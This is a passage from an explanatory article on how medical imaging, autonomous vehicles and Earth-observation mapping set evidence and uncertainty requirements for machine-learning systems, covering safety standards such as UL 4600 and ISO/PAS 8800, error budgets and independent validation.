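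It is hard to show that few such situations remain. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*N*. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A major software update could make much of that evidence outdated. Simulation reduces the number of real miles needed, but it covers only situations that someone has modelled, as the loss of the lunar lander showed.

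ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends this approach to the AI inside road vehicles. It covers the training data as well as the model, and calls for monitoring after deployment. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Companies choose indicators that test whether the assumptions in their argument hold true on the road, and the standard sets no general pass mark for a model's accuracy.

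For example, a company might assume that its cars miss fewer than one in 10,000 stopped vehicles within 80 m in fog. If later data show one miss in 1,000, its safety argument has failed, even if no car has crashed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar evidence about detection distances and camera problems that went undetected, but after crashes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer to asking for a confidence in each output. In its 2024 guidance, a concept paper on machine learning, the agency asks applicants to define a system's operating conditions and to monitor whether inputs stay within them and whether outputs meet a specified level of confidence. A system that checks only its confidence could miss an unfamiliar input, as the earlier examples of silent failures in scans show.

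The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. A company can therefore follow a standard closely, partly or not at all before its cars reach the road. Fallbacks also differ, since a driverless car can often pull over, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

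### Maps: an error budget and an independent check

Earth observation inherits its rules from metrology, the science of measurement. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which international standards bodies publish, describes how to list every source of error, express each one as a standard deviation and combine them. Some of these figures come from repeated measurements, and others from sources such as an instrument's calibration certificate. For a quantity that is the difference between two measurements, the formula is

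variance of the difference = *u*₁² + *u*₂² − 2*r* *u*₁*u*₂,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two standard errors and *r* is the correlation between them.

Suppose two maps give the height of the same forest in different years, each with a standard error of 5 m. If the errors are independent, the change in height has a standard error of about 7 m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both maps underestimate tall trees, the standard error of the change is about 3 m. Correlated errors can therefore make an estimate of change over time more certain, although they can also make a regional total less certain. A map user needs to know the correlation to calculate the uncertainty of either.

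QA4EO, a space-agency framework, applies these ideas to satellite data. Under it, producers should give each product a quality indicator that users can trace through documented steps to an agreed reference standard. The framework is voluntary, and so is the *Guide* for most maps. Rules for payments can be stricter, as with the deductions for carbon credits under TREES.

Neural networks are difficult to fit into an error budget. An engineer can calculate how noise in a satellite image changes a network's output, because the network is a known formula. But that calculation leaves out the error caused by a forest type that was missing from the training data. The map's producer has to estimate this error by comparing the map with independent measurements from that type of forest.

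Those measurements also contain errors. Suppose the differences between a biomass map and field plots have a standard deviation of 30 tonnes per hectare, and the plots have a standard error of 18. If the two sets of errors are independent and unbiased, the map's standard error is √(30² − 18²), or 24. A producer who ignores the error in the plots would attribute all 30 tonnes to the map. Even a probability sample of plots can't reveal an error that the plots share with the map, such as bias from the equation used to estimate tree weight.

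### Where the demands meet and where they differ

| | Medical imaging | Vehicles and robots | Earth observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the confidence must refer to | average accuracy for defined patients; many experts also want the risk for each patient | safe behaviour of the whole system within set conditions | the error of a pixel, an area or a total |
| Evidence | independent test cases, confidence intervals, results by group, studies with doctors | a safety argument, tests of dangerous situations, data from use | an error budget and independent measurements |
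| Who checks it | regulators or outside assessors, then hospitals | the company and independent assessors; authorities in some cases | the producer and users; auditors if payments depend on it |
| What happens when confidence is low | a doctor reviews the case or repeats the scan | the system slows down, stops safely or hands over control | users wait, collect more data or accept a smaller payment |

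Doctors, safety engineers and map users all want evidence from cases that the developer did not use for training, and a clear statement of where that evidence applies. They also want separate results for the conditions or groups in which errors are likely to differ. They differ mainly in how much time they have for a check. A map user can often wait weeks for another measurement and a radiologist can take a second look, but a car may have only seconds, so its engineers have to validate both the estimate and the fallback.

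No current method can guarantee the chance of error for a particular patient, road scene or forest plot in conditions unlike any in the test data. With more data, an estimate can be based on a narrower group of similar cases, and monitoring can detect some unfamiliar conditions. A regulator or buyer can reasonably demand both, along with a rule for what to do when conditions differ from those tested.
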